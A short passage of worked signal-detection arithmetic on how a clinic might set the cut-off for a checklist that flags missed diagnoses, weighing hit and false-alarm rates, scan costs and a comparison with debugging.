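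The clinic can follow up fewer false leads by requiring a higher rating. The original rates give a *d*′ of about 2.56. If that stays the same, a cut-off that lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% would also lower the hit rate to about 59%. At *q* = 20%, the clinic would then find 12 missed diagnoses per 100 patients instead of 18, but follow up only about 62 leads instead of 516. If each follow-up is a $500 scan, the cost per diagnosis found would fall from about $14,300 to $2,600. It makes sense to use the strict cut-off for scans and biopsies and keep the loose one for cheap blood tests.

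These rates may be too optimistic for diagnoses that a model has omitted. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the same checklist would produce about 15 false leads per patient. At *q* = 20%, the clinic would follow up 125 leads for every diagnosis found, compared with 29 at the original rates. A clinic should therefore measure both rates on its own past cases before using the checklist.

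Wrong leads are often less of a problem in debugging, because an engineer can check many leads in a couple of minutes each. At the original rates and *q* = 20%, an engineer would find one missed root cause for every 29 leads checked, which would take about an hour.
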